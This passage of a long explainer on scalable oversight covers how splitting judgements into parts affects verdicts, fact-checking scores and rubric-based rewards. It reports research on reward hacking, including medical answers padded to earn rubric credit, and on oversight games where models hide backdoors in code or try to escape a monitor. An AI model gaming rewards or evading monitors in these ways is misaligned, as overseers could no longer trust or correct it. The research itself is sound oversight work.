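| Oregon students' later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

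Equal weights beat the average person in every study. In three of the four studies that compared them, they also beat weights that researchers had fitted to data and then tested on new cases. Dawes concluded that people are much better at choosing and scoring the relevant information than at combining it.

In another study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, who all later died. The doctors scored several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A statistical formula that combined their feature scores did predict survival, so the doctors had noticed useful information but failed to carry it into their overall ratings.

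Dawes also describes a dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use. The opposing sides had been arguing about each bullet as a whole, which mixed questions of policy with questions of ballistics. Researchers asked policymakers to name the effects that mattered and ballistics experts to rate each bullet on them. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the effects equally. The resulting scores identified a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the existing one and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

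This is good evidence for combining sub-judgements mechanically, provided that a higher score on each one always counts in favour or always counts against, whatever the other scores are. "Number of detailed citations" fails this test, because detail improves a report if its sources are real and makes it more misleading if they are invented. Adding the scores also lets good ones outweigh a fatal flaw. Dawes defends correlation as a measure by pointing out that most choices are between alternatives. That defence fits an overseer choosing between two drafts better than one deciding whether a single system is safe.

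The people and the formulas also had the same information, already broken into measures. No formula could have corrected the verdicts on the deception transcripts, because the subtasks left out the deciding question. So it makes sense to have a person look for missing questions at the end. If they find one, Dawes's evidence suggests scoring the answer and adding that score to the formula, instead of adjusting the final verdict by intuition.

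### Combining probabilities

Pass-or-fail answers leave out how sure the judges are. If 20 independent premises are each 90% likely to be true, each would pass as "probably true", but the chance that all are true is only 12%.

Judges can instead give probabilities. If a conclusion $C$ rests on premises $B_1, \dots, B_k$, then

$$P(C) \ge P(C \mid B_1, \dots, B_k) \times P(B_1) \times P(B_2 \mid B_1) \times \dots \times P(B_k \mid B_1, \dots, B_{k-1})$$

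The vertical bar means "given that". The right-hand side is a minimum because the conclusion might be true for some other reason. Ought's experiment on film reviews collected estimates of this kind.

A judge who sees only premise $B_2$ can estimate $P(B_2)$, but the formula uses $P(B_2 \mid B_1)$. Suppose two premises are each 90% likely. If they are independent, the chance that both are true is 81%, but if they are always either both true or both false, it is 90%. In this case, treating the premises as independent makes the verdict too cautious.

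With separate pieces of evidence for one conclusion, the same mistake can make the verdict far too confident. Here the usual rule multiplies odds:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{starting odds} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_k$$

The likelihood ratio $L_i$ is how many times more likely finding $i$ is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Unless the findings are independent, each ratio has to take account of the findings before it.

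Suppose ten findings each double the odds that an AI system is safe, starting from even odds. If the findings are independent, the final odds are $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%. If they all rest on one assumption and would succeed or fail together, the other nine add nothing to the first, and the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. Multiplying the findings as if they were independent would then give the wrong verdict, even if each judge had the right level of confidence in their own finding.

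A small doubt about a shared assumption can matter more than the number of findings. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and that if it is, all ten findings would look just as good whether or not the system was safe. If the findings are otherwise independent, the odds come to slightly less than 10 to 1. Another hundred findings based on the same assumption could not raise them above 10 to 1.

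### Why current methods struggle with linked evidence

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing scalable oversight methods cannot recombine sub-judgements that are both probabilistic and correlated. They focus on overall safety assessments, which estimate the chance that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Such an assessment might combine many papers, each with its own uncertainty. AI debate, by contrast, usually divides a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, and the rule for recombining those steps is simple.

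Sub-judgements may be correlated because AI agents share training data, internal parameters or a flawed reward model, or because human reviewers share biases. The research may also share methods and assumptions, as when ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Checking the findings for dependence in pairs isn't enough, because three findings can be dependent even when every pair is independent. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. Findings can also become linked suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, all the studies that assumed it couldn't become unreliable at once.

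One way to simplify the problem is to base the assessment on a few key studies. But if an AI agent chooses them, the overseer has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues make several other suggestions:

- An agent could condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies. Developers would score these by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them.
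- Researchers could design new oversight methods for correlated evidence and test whether they help non-experts on tasks that experts can already judge.
- Developers could test how well AI agents predict sets of events that are linked in known ways.
- Safety assessors could map the links with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams showing how the probability of each claim depends on others.

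These are research proposals, and some have clear limits. If a whole body of research shares a false assumption, a condensed version could score well by repeating its false conclusions. A belief network can represent a link only if someone includes it. Testing agents on linked events seems the most direct way to learn whether they can handle this kind of evidence, though success with familiar links would not guarantee success with unfamiliar ones.

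### Errors passed from helper to helper

Recursive reward modelling can also pass errors from one generation of agents to the next. If a helper consistently overlooks a fault, the agent trained with its help may learn to commit that fault, and may then overlook it when helping to judge its successor. Leike and colleagues leave open whether such errors build up or whether training can be set up to correct them.

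A simple model shows what is at stake. Let $e_k$ be the error of agent $k$, $d$ the new error that each round adds, and $c$ the fraction of the helper's error that passes to the next agent:

$$e_k = c\,e_{k-1} + d$$

Suppose $d$ is 1 and the first agent's error is also 1. If half of each agent's error passes to the next, the error levels off at about 2. If all of it passes on, the tenth agent's error is 10. If each round multiplies the inherited error by $c = 1.5$, the tenth agent's error is about 113.

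Leike and colleagues suggest limiting errors by using groups of agents or by training agents to look for and counteract mistakes. As with human voters, a group helps only if its members make different mistakes, and copies of one model may make the same ones.

Leike and colleagues think an argument similar to mathematical induction could show that every agent in the chain is aligned, meaning that it acts as its users intend, if errors stay within bounds and reward modelling produces aligned agents. People can train the first agent without help. If an aligned helper always leads to an aligned successor, the second agent is aligned, and so is the third, and so on. It is not enough for a nearly aligned helper to lead to a nearly aligned successor, because the error could grow slightly at each step.

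Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on a chain of this kind. In their model, a trusted AI system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. They treat each step as a contest and rate the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the overseer's score is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

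$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The overseer must win at every step, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is $p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$, the same kind of product as in the 20-step argument. Adding steps makes each one easier to win but creates more chances to fail.

For example, suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage against an opponent of equal general ability, and the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. A single step would succeed 9% of the time, four equal steps 33%, and eight equal steps 27%. When opponents have the advantage at equal ability, Engels and colleagues' calculations suggest that one step is best.

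To estimate real scores, they had language models play four games:

- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer.
- In Debate, a judge chooses between two models arguing for opposite answers.
- In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario.

They measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between models' answers. For a final system 400 points stronger than the first overseer, they estimated that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, on one set of questions, stronger models were better at judging debates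 but no better at winning them.

These percentages are not forecasts for recursive reward modelling. The models were playing roles in simplified games, and no overseer trained its successor. Engels and colleagues measured only single contests and calculated the results for longer chains. They acknowledge that links between real steps could make errors grow or shrink. Their model also treats every step as a complete success or failure, so it cannot represent a system that passes its check with a small bias and carries that bias into its judgement of the next system.

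## How the choice of split changes the finding

Two people can split the same text sensibly, check every piece correctly and still report different results. One example is the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in physics and medicine", whose only error is "medicine", because her second prize was in chemistry.

One checker splits the sentence into four claims: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won a Nobel Prize in physics, and she won one in medicine. All but the last are true, so the sentence scores 75%. Another checker splits it into two claims, one about her birth and one about her prizes. The claim about her prizes counts as false because part of it is wrong, so the sentence scores 50%. The checkers agree about every fact, but the first effectively gives half credit for the prizes and the second gives none.

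Other splits move the score further.

| Split | True pieces | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two claims | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Four single facts | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Four single facts, plus "she won a Nobel Prize" | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Single facts, leaving out the prize in medicine | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Four facts about "Curie", checked against a biography of her husband Pierre | 1 of 4 | 25% |

A split can change a result by omitting something, by dividing one issue into more pieces than another, or by removing context the judge needs. Psychologists documented the first two effects in people long before anyone split text for an AI to check.

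### Causes missing from the list

Engineers use fault trees to organise the ways a system can fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how the design of a tree for the event "a car fails to start" affected people's estimates. The trees had between four and eight branches.

Suppose people who see a full tree blame the ignition or the starter motor for 35% of failures and put 10% under "all other problems". If someone deletes those two branches, "all other problems" should rise to 45%, because cars still fail for the same reasons. But Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were quite insensitive to what a tree left out. Too little of the missing probability moves to "all other problems", so the causes still listed look more likely than they are.

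Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect causes missing from a fault tree: they might not think of those causes, they might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they might trust the tree to list everything important. The researchers varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately watched people come up with causes and sort them into categories. People neglected the missing causes mainly because they did not think of them, though unclear categories sometimes made the problem worse.

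The "anything else?" question that often ends a checklist may not lead overseers to report unlisted problems, because the list has already directed their attention elsewhere. The split used for the deception transcripts had no such question, and it also left out the question of whether the assistant was deceptive.

### Why more pieces attract more weight

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important to people when it was presented as two branches. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. The number of items people judge may therefore matter more than how fully each is described.

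Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such effects. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, $s$, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

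Listing the specific possibilities within a description tends to increase its support. Suppose three explanations for a program's failure are equally plausible, and each has a support of 1 when named. "One of the other two" should have a support of 2, but it gets only 1.5 because the two explanations aren't named. Someone who judges each explanation separately against the rest then gives it a probability of $1/(1 + 1.5)$, or 40%, so the three probabilities add up to 120%.

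Each judgement looks consistent on its own, because each explanation gets 40% and its alternative gets 60%. The excess appears only when someone combines the answers, as an overseer would by asking different people about different possible faults and adding up the risks. Tversky and Koehler found a weaker effect when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so asking "in how many of 100 programs like this?" may reduce the excess but not remove it.

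Fox and Clemen (2005) studied a related effect called partition dependence. People who divide probability among a set of categories tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little. For example, a reviewer might believe there is a 20% chance that a paper's main flaw is statistical, but give an answer halfway between that belief and an equal share. The answer would be 35% with two categories, "statistics" and "anything else", but 20% with five categories, even though the reviewer knows the same things about the paper in both cases.

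The weights of criteria can shift in the same way. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found that people give a criterion more weight when it is divided into parts. A judge who weights accuracy and clarity equally gives each half the weight. If accuracy is then split into "accuracy of numbers" and "accuracy of quotations", and the judge weights all three criteria equally, accuracy gets two-thirds. Most people would probably adjust somewhat for the overlap, but whoever writes the criteria can still influence the verdict without assigning any weights.

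### The same biographies under different splits

Automatic fact-checking makes these effects easier to measure because researchers can split the same text in many ways. FActScore, a widely used method from 2023, has a language model divide a text into small subclaims. Another model checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and the score is the percentage of subclaims that the source supports.

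In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied FActScore to existing biographies that 12 language models had each written about the same 500 people. They kept the biographies and the checking method fixed and changed how they split the text. The table shows four of the splits, with scores in percent.

| Split | Subclaims per biography | Average of 12 models | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Alpaca 13B |
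|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest facts, the team's own method | 43.5 | 33.0 | 51.1 | 48.2 | 38.9 |
| FActScore's original method | 32.6 | 35.3 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 40.8 |
| WiCE, a coarser method | 20.2 | 33.0 | 54.8 | 51.4 | 35.1 |
| PredPatt, based on grammar | 33.2 | 24.1 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 30.0 |

PredPatt scored 24.1%, while the other splits all scored between 33.0% and 35.3%, so PredPatt accounts for most of the range. The finest and coarsest splits had the same average, even though the finest produced more than twice as many subclaims.

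Despite that shared average, moving from the finest split to the coarsest raised GPT-4's score by 3.7 points and lowered Alpaca 13B's by 3.8. Alpaca wrote short biographies, which yielded only about 11 subclaims each under the coarse split. FActScore penalises texts with fewer than ten, which may explain some of the drop.

GPT-4 wrote the most accurate biographies according to every split except PredPatt, which put ChatGPT narrowly ahead. PredPatt builds subclaims from the grammatical structure of a sentence, and a language model then turns them into ordinary English. Some of the results were strange, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." Only 86% of PredPatt's subclaims were supported by the original sentence, compared with 94% or more for the other methods.

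Removing the unsupported subclaims raised PredPatt's average to 27.6%, still below the other splits, which then scored between 35.6% and 38.0%. Some of PredPatt's remaining subclaims followed from the text but were hard to check, such as "Rights are civil", taken from a mention of civil rights.

### When a piece loses its context

Splitting a biography can produce subclaims such as "He was a director", which don't identify the person. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) used the same biographies to study ways of restoring context. One way is to rewrite each sentence to stand alone before splitting it. Another is to show the checker a short subclaim alongside a version with context, and ask it to verify only the short one.

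The original method scored 33.00%. Changing both the split and the way of checking gave 61.51%, the highest score in the study, so the difference cannot be attributed to the split alone. The table shows the effect of each change separately.

| | Checker sees the subclaim without added context | Checker also sees context |
|---|---|---|
| Split the original sentence | 33.00 | 41.53 |
| Rewrite the sentence to stand alone, then split it | 44.60 | 61.51 |

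The new split adds 11.60 points with the old check and 19.98 with the new one. The new check adds 8.53 points with the old split and 16.91 with the new one. Because each change has a larger effect when the other is also present, the total gain of 28.51 points can't be divided between them in a single correct way. But changing the split alone made a difference of at least 11.60 points in this comparison, much more than the 2.3 points that separated the splits other than PredPatt in the earlier study.

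The team also had a model write each subclaim twice, once in short form and once with its context. Adding context changed about 16% of the verdicts from false to true and about 3% from true to false. Nearly half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun. For example, the checker rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted it once "Susan Sarandon" replaced "she". It accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper" but rejected it once the context identified the writer as Nikole Hannah-Jones and the school as Wesleyan University.

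Added context can also be wrong. One rewritten subclaim about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera gave him another wrestler's real name. The checker then rejected the true statement that he began his wrestling career. It accepted the original statement when it received the context separately and had to verify only the statement itself.

Separating the claim from its context seems the better method, but its higher score does not prove that it is more accurate. Separating them changed 16.50% of verdicts from false to true and only 0.48% from true to false. Some of those changes clearly corrected mistakes caused by missing context. Others might have happened because the checker, a small model by current standards, treated the context as evidence for the claim. The examples support the first explanation, but the scores alone don't show how often each one applies.

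Restoring context can also create duplicates. If every sentence about Quentin Tarantino begins by identifying him as an American filmmaker, splitting the sentences repeats that fact each time. The team measured the effect with CORE, a filter that selects distinct and informative subclaims. It removed about half of the subclaims but lowered the score for rewritten and split sentences only from 44.60% to 40.89% with the old check and from 61.51% to 59.18% with the new one. Duplicates therefore accounted for only a small part of the difference between methods, although the filter missed some, including several versions of the fact that Dr. Dre was a rapper.

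### Medical advice cut into facts

Biographies are easy to divide because they consist largely of separate facts about one person, whereas medical advice contains conditions, suggestions and remarks about a particular patient. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) studied 300 replies to patients' questions. They started with replies that verified doctors had posted on Reddit, then had a language model add explanations and sympathetic remarks without changing the advice.

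They split the replies into claims with FActScore's method, with VeriScore's, which selects only claims that seem checkable, and with MedScore, which they designed for medical answers. They then checked all the claims in four ways. The scores are percentages.

| Split | Claims per reply | GPT-4o's own knowledge | A medical model's own knowledge | The doctor's original reply | Medical literature |
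|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32 | 84 | 81 | 45 |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70 | 95 | 93 | 63 |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 82 | 94 | 94 | 65 |

When GPT-4o was the checker, the same replies scored 32%, 70% or 82%. A reader might conclude that the advice was dangerous if they saw only the 32%, or fairly reliable if they saw only the 82%.

For example, the data included a sentence telling a patient that they might be referred to a specialist if the tests were rare or uncommon. FActScore's method split this into claims including "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon", neither of which the original sentence asserted. The method also extracted claims such as "I spoke to your doctor", which no medical source could confirm. GPT-4o usually marked such claims false, while the medical model accepted most of them. This helps explain why the choice of split changed the score by 50 points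 with one checker and by only 11 with the other.

Two people checked the claims from three replies and judged 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid, 28 of MedScore's 39 and 9 of VeriScore's 10. Three replies are too few for reliable rates, but the difference is in the direction GPT-4o's scores would suggest.

VeriScore's high score has a different weakness. VeriScore found no claims in 44 of the 300 replies, and the team excluded those replies from its average. Huang and colleagues argue that extracting so few claims inflates the score, but that would be true only if the claims VeriScore left out were more likely to fail than the ones it kept.

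### Which split finds the errors?

A change in score alone does not show which split leads to better verdicts. To find out, researchers need texts whose accuracy people have already judged. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) compared splits in six tests that used such texts. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported texts, so a method cannot do well just by accepting everything.

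FActScore's method produced about 23 subclaims per text and scored a macro-F1 of 65.5. A method that averaged fewer than two subclaims scored 65.9, and the researchers' own method, which produced about eight, scored 71.8. These results suggest that a moderate number works best, but the methods also differed in other ways. The one with the fewest subclaims used a different checker, and the researchers had trained their own splitter with feedback from the checker used in the tests. VeriScore's method, which did not have that training, also produced about eight subclaims and scored 69.8.

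The coarse method did especially badly on long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. It accepted 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. The team's method accepted 61% of the supported answers and caught 50% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues suggest that when a claim combines several facts, a search is less likely to find evidence against the one that is wrong.

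This is the reverse of the Marie Curie example, where the coarse split gave the lower score because the checker noticed that "medicine" was wrong and rejected the whole claim about prizes. A checker who missed that detail would accept the whole claim, and the score would be 100%. Larger pieces therefore make a test stricter only if the checker can still find the errors inside them.

### When correcting the split changes little

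Work on veterinary advice gives some evidence that the problem can be small. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) checked whether AI-written answers to veterinary questions agreed with the excerpts they cited. A language model split each passage into claims, with access to the preceding text so it could fill in missing context.

The team examined 120 randomly chosen passages and found faults in 11 of the splits. Five shifted the meaning slightly, three needed further division, two left references unresolved, and one produced an uninformative claim. The team found no invented claims or omissions. They corrected the faulty splits by hand and reran the checks. The scores of those 11 passages changed by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change across all 120 passages was 0.006.

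This is encouraging evidence that a capable model with enough context can split short passages reliably. It doesn't rule out the larger differences seen elsewhere, because the team corrected mistakes within one style of splitting without comparing styles. Both splits of the Marie Curie sentence are free of mistakes, but their scores differ by 25 points. A change of 0.07 could also matter to a developer who approves only answers above a fixed score, if some answers score close to that cutoff.

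### What an overseer can correct

Missing context is the easiest of these problems to correct. The splitter can use the surrounding text to keep conditions attached to the advice they limit and to replace pronouns with names. The judge can also see the context separately, as in the DnDScore method, so that small claims don't have to be expanded into large ones. Supplying context works less well when the meaning depends on remarks scattered throughout a document, as in some of the film reviews Ought used.

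Uneven numbers of pieces require a different remedy. A filter can remove duplicates, but a topic can also have many distinct pieces. Suppose someone adds eight more true facts about Marie Curie's birth to the original four single facts. Her sentence would then score 11 of 12, or 92%, although the error about her prize is just as serious. The overseer can prevent this by setting a weight for each topic before splitting it:

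$$S = \sum_j W_j \times \frac{\text{true pieces about topic } j}{\text{all pieces about topic } j}$$

Here $W_j$ is the weight of topic $j$, and the weights add up to 1. If birth and prizes each have a weight of one half, the score is 75% whether there are two facts about her birth or ten. Similarly, adding requirements below a branch of PaperBench's rubric tree does not increase that branch's weight.

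Even with these weights, someone has to decide whether the half-right claim about prizes deserves half credit. If the claim isn't split, the weighted score is 50%. Whether partial success is worth anything may differ between a biography and a drug dose. It is harder to say whether any one split is right regardless of purpose.

Kartáč and colleagues weight each claim by the harm it could cause if it were wrong. A language model rates the harm from 1 to 5, and they raise that rating to the power of 2.426. They chose this exponent so that, if all five ratings were equally common, claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight. A claim rated 5, such as one about a dose that could injure an animal, counts about 50 times as much as a claim rated 1.

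Weighting claims by potential harm keeps a list of harmless facts from hiding a dangerous error, but the score still depends partly on how the passage is split. A passage with one supported and one unsupported claim, both rated 5, scores 50%. Splitting the supported claim into two that are also rated 5 raises the score to 67%. To prevent this, the two new claims would have to share the original's weight. The ratings are also open to dispute, since veterinary experts agreed less about potential harm (0.46) than about whether an excerpt supported a claim (0.62), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

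Omissions are the hardest to correct, because no weight or filter can restore a missing piece. One option is to penalise a split that produces nothing to check. Huang and colleagues tried this on a second set of medical answers, written by members of the public, in which people had marked the passages that contained causes, suggestions or other information. They first measured the share of each method's claims that came from those passages, which was 82% for VeriScore's method and 65% for MedScore's. They then deducted points whenever a method extracted no claims from an answer that contained such a passage. VeriScore's method fell to 47%, while MedScore's fell only to 63%.

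That penalty catches answers that a method skips completely, but not individual missing facts. A more thorough check would look for the piece that covers each statement in the original text. Even this can find only what the text contains, so it would not reveal the dropouts that the invented drug-trial report left out.

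## Training an AI against a decomposed judgement

If an overseer splits a judgement into the wrong questions, the verdict on a finished output will be bad. Using that verdict as a reward also changes what the agent produces next. The agent improves on whatever the questions cover, and nothing in the reward stops other aspects of its output from getting worse.

Suppose five qualities of an answer matter equally, but a rubric lists only four. An answer that scores 0.8 on all five qualities gets 0.80 from the rubric and is worth 0.80. Another answer scores 0.95 on the four listed qualities and 0 on the fifth. It gets 0.95 from the rubric but is worth only

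$$\frac{4 \times 0.95 + 0}{5} = 0.76$$

Training favours the second answer, although it is worse. If the fifth quality had fallen only to 0.3, the second answer would have been worth 0.82, an improvement. So the harm depends on how the omitted quality changes. It may rise with the others, since an agent that learns to organise its facts may also become easier to read. It is likely to fall if it competes with them. For example, if a rubric rewards facts and has no criterion for brevity, each extra fact can raise the score and extra length never lowers it.

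### How a rubric becomes a reward

Researchers first used detailed rubrics to test models. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, and an AI model checks which criteria an answer meets. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes them as attractive for training too, because they extend reinforcement learning to tasks without automatically checkable answers.

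Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model this way on medical and scientific questions. Physicians' time is expensive, so an AI model wrote the criteria, usually with a reference answer in front of it. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. For a question about how much bicarbonate to give a patient, the criteria included using the right formula and recommending a safe first dose. Training then repeated four steps:

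1. The agent writes 16 answers to a question.
2. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
3. The weighted average of those decisions becomes the answer's reward.
4. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The last step uses the difference between each reward $R_i$ and the average for the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

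$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

If four answers get 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, their values of $A_i$ are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all of them get full marks, the agent learns nothing from the rubric. In one run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers got full marks for 41.2% of the prompts late in training.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with a different second step. The judge read all the criteria, then rated the answer as a whole with a single score from 1 to 10. The table compares this method with scoring that used no rubric, on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

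| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9 |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that an AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
| A rubric that an AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

The best rubric beat unaided holistic scoring by 12 points, but a reference answer alone accounted for nearly 8 of those points. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which favours models trained on rubrics. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with no rubric, the gain over unaided holistic scoring was smaller, up to 7% in relative terms.

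### When the score rises and quality falls

An agent can raise its score by finding answers that the judge wrongly credits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and again with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three frontier models reviewed the criteria for which the agent had just gained credit. On medical questions, the share of this new credit that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. In about a third of all the mistakes, the judge passed a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them.

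A better judge cannot correct for criteria the rubric leaves out. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when they compared answers without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

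This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or the answer to leave something out. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated.

All these judges were AI models, and people might have preferred different answers. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that AI judges without a rubric tend to favour longer answers. Training had made the answers longer, so this bias should have helped the trained model and doesn't explain why the judges preferred the untrained one.

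*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar decline in medical advice and traced part of it to the way the reward combined the criteria. After training, a small model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

When the reward is a weighted sum, this behaviour can increase it. In a test on answers written before training, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. An agent that finds the crucial decision difficult can therefore make up the lost reward by adding easier material.

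The researchers then changed the reward in several ways. The table shows two scores, both graded by an AI model. "Coverage" is how many of HealthBench's case-specific criteria the answers met, weighted by importance. "Appropriateness" is how well the answers did on separate physician-written criteria kept out of training.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
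| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same criteria, in groups that must pass together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from a judge who sees all the criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that fails it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. No version came close to the untrained model's score of 54.1, which it achieved partly by giving cautious answers that met few of the case-specific criteria.

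A single overall score did well here too, as it had for Gunjal and colleagues. This complicates the earlier finding that AI judges often grade long lists of criteria more accurately one at a time. Even if separate grading gives the most accurate answer on each criterion, adding up those answers may produce a reward that is easier to exploit.

The decline did not occur in every domain. In creative and practical writing, two AI judges without rubrics almost always preferred the trained model, and in dialogue they preferred it more often than not. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, so a developer who used only one of them as an independent check could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which judge they chose.

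### Limiting the damage

Stopping training earlier can help. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, regularly graded a model's answers to medical questions with both the training judge and a stronger AI judge. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, so a developer who saw only that score would have had no reason to stop.

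Yang and colleagues also tried hiding a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the agent could not rely on any one of them. With half hidden, the average score the stronger judge gave late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The best scores during training barely changed, so the method mainly reduced the later decline. It also cannot add criteria that are missing from the list.

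In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) examined how scores on individual criteria changed as the total score rose. They sorted the criteria for chat answers into five areas, such as factual reliability and communication style. Scores on criteria about conciseness fell steadily as the total rose. Areas with many heavily weighted criteria dominated the reward, so the agent could gain by neglecting the others. Giving each area equal weight raised the average late-training score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 67.4 to 72.5. The untrained model scored 61.8, so even the unbalanced rubric had improved it overall.

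Equal weights don't help when an area has no criteria, and each prompt's rubric covered only two to five areas. Xia and colleagues therefore added a reward model trained on holistic preferences. They predicted this model's score from the rubric scores, then rewarded the part the rubric scores could not explain. If people like clear answers and the rubric omits clarity, the unexplained part should retain some of that preference. In their chat experiments, this worked better than using either reward alone or adding the two. The unexplained part may also contain preferences that mislead people, such as a liking for confident prose, so it can bring back some of the problems a rubric is meant to avoid.

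### Who should write the questions?

Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a split and another name what it omits. A person then has to decide only whether a suggested omission matters, which is easier than thinking of it. In the five-quality example, a critic who named the fifth quality would lower the second answer's score from 0.95 to 0.76, and the better answer would win.

Reviewing the rubric once before training may not be enough, because training changes what the agent writes. For example, a criterion against burying urgent advice under thousands of characters may seem unnecessary until a model starts writing that way. The critic therefore needs to see recent outputs as well as the rubric. If the critic is rewarded for every missing criterion that a person agrees to add, it may suggest many minor ones, each of which takes weight away from the important criteria.

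Attempts to anticipate failures have so far brought small gains at best. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the AI-written pitfalls from their rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that predicting a model's most serious mistakes often takes human expertise. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, removing the conditions that could fail a group lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. These criteria came from models that had not been trained to find omissions, so a critic trained to find them might do better.

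Leike and colleagues' alternative is to judge a split by later real-world outcomes. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, tested a related idea on an agent that divides a task among copies of itself. Before a copy starts a subtask, the parent agent writes a weighted rubric for the subtask, which it cannot change afterwards. The same model later uses the rubric to score the copy's work, and that score becomes the copy's reward.

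To train the rubric writing, Lyu and colleagues ran several attempts at the same subtask and found out which had succeeded. They then compared each success with each failure and calculated a penalty:

$$\max(0,\; \delta - s_{\text{success}} + s_{\text{failure}})$$

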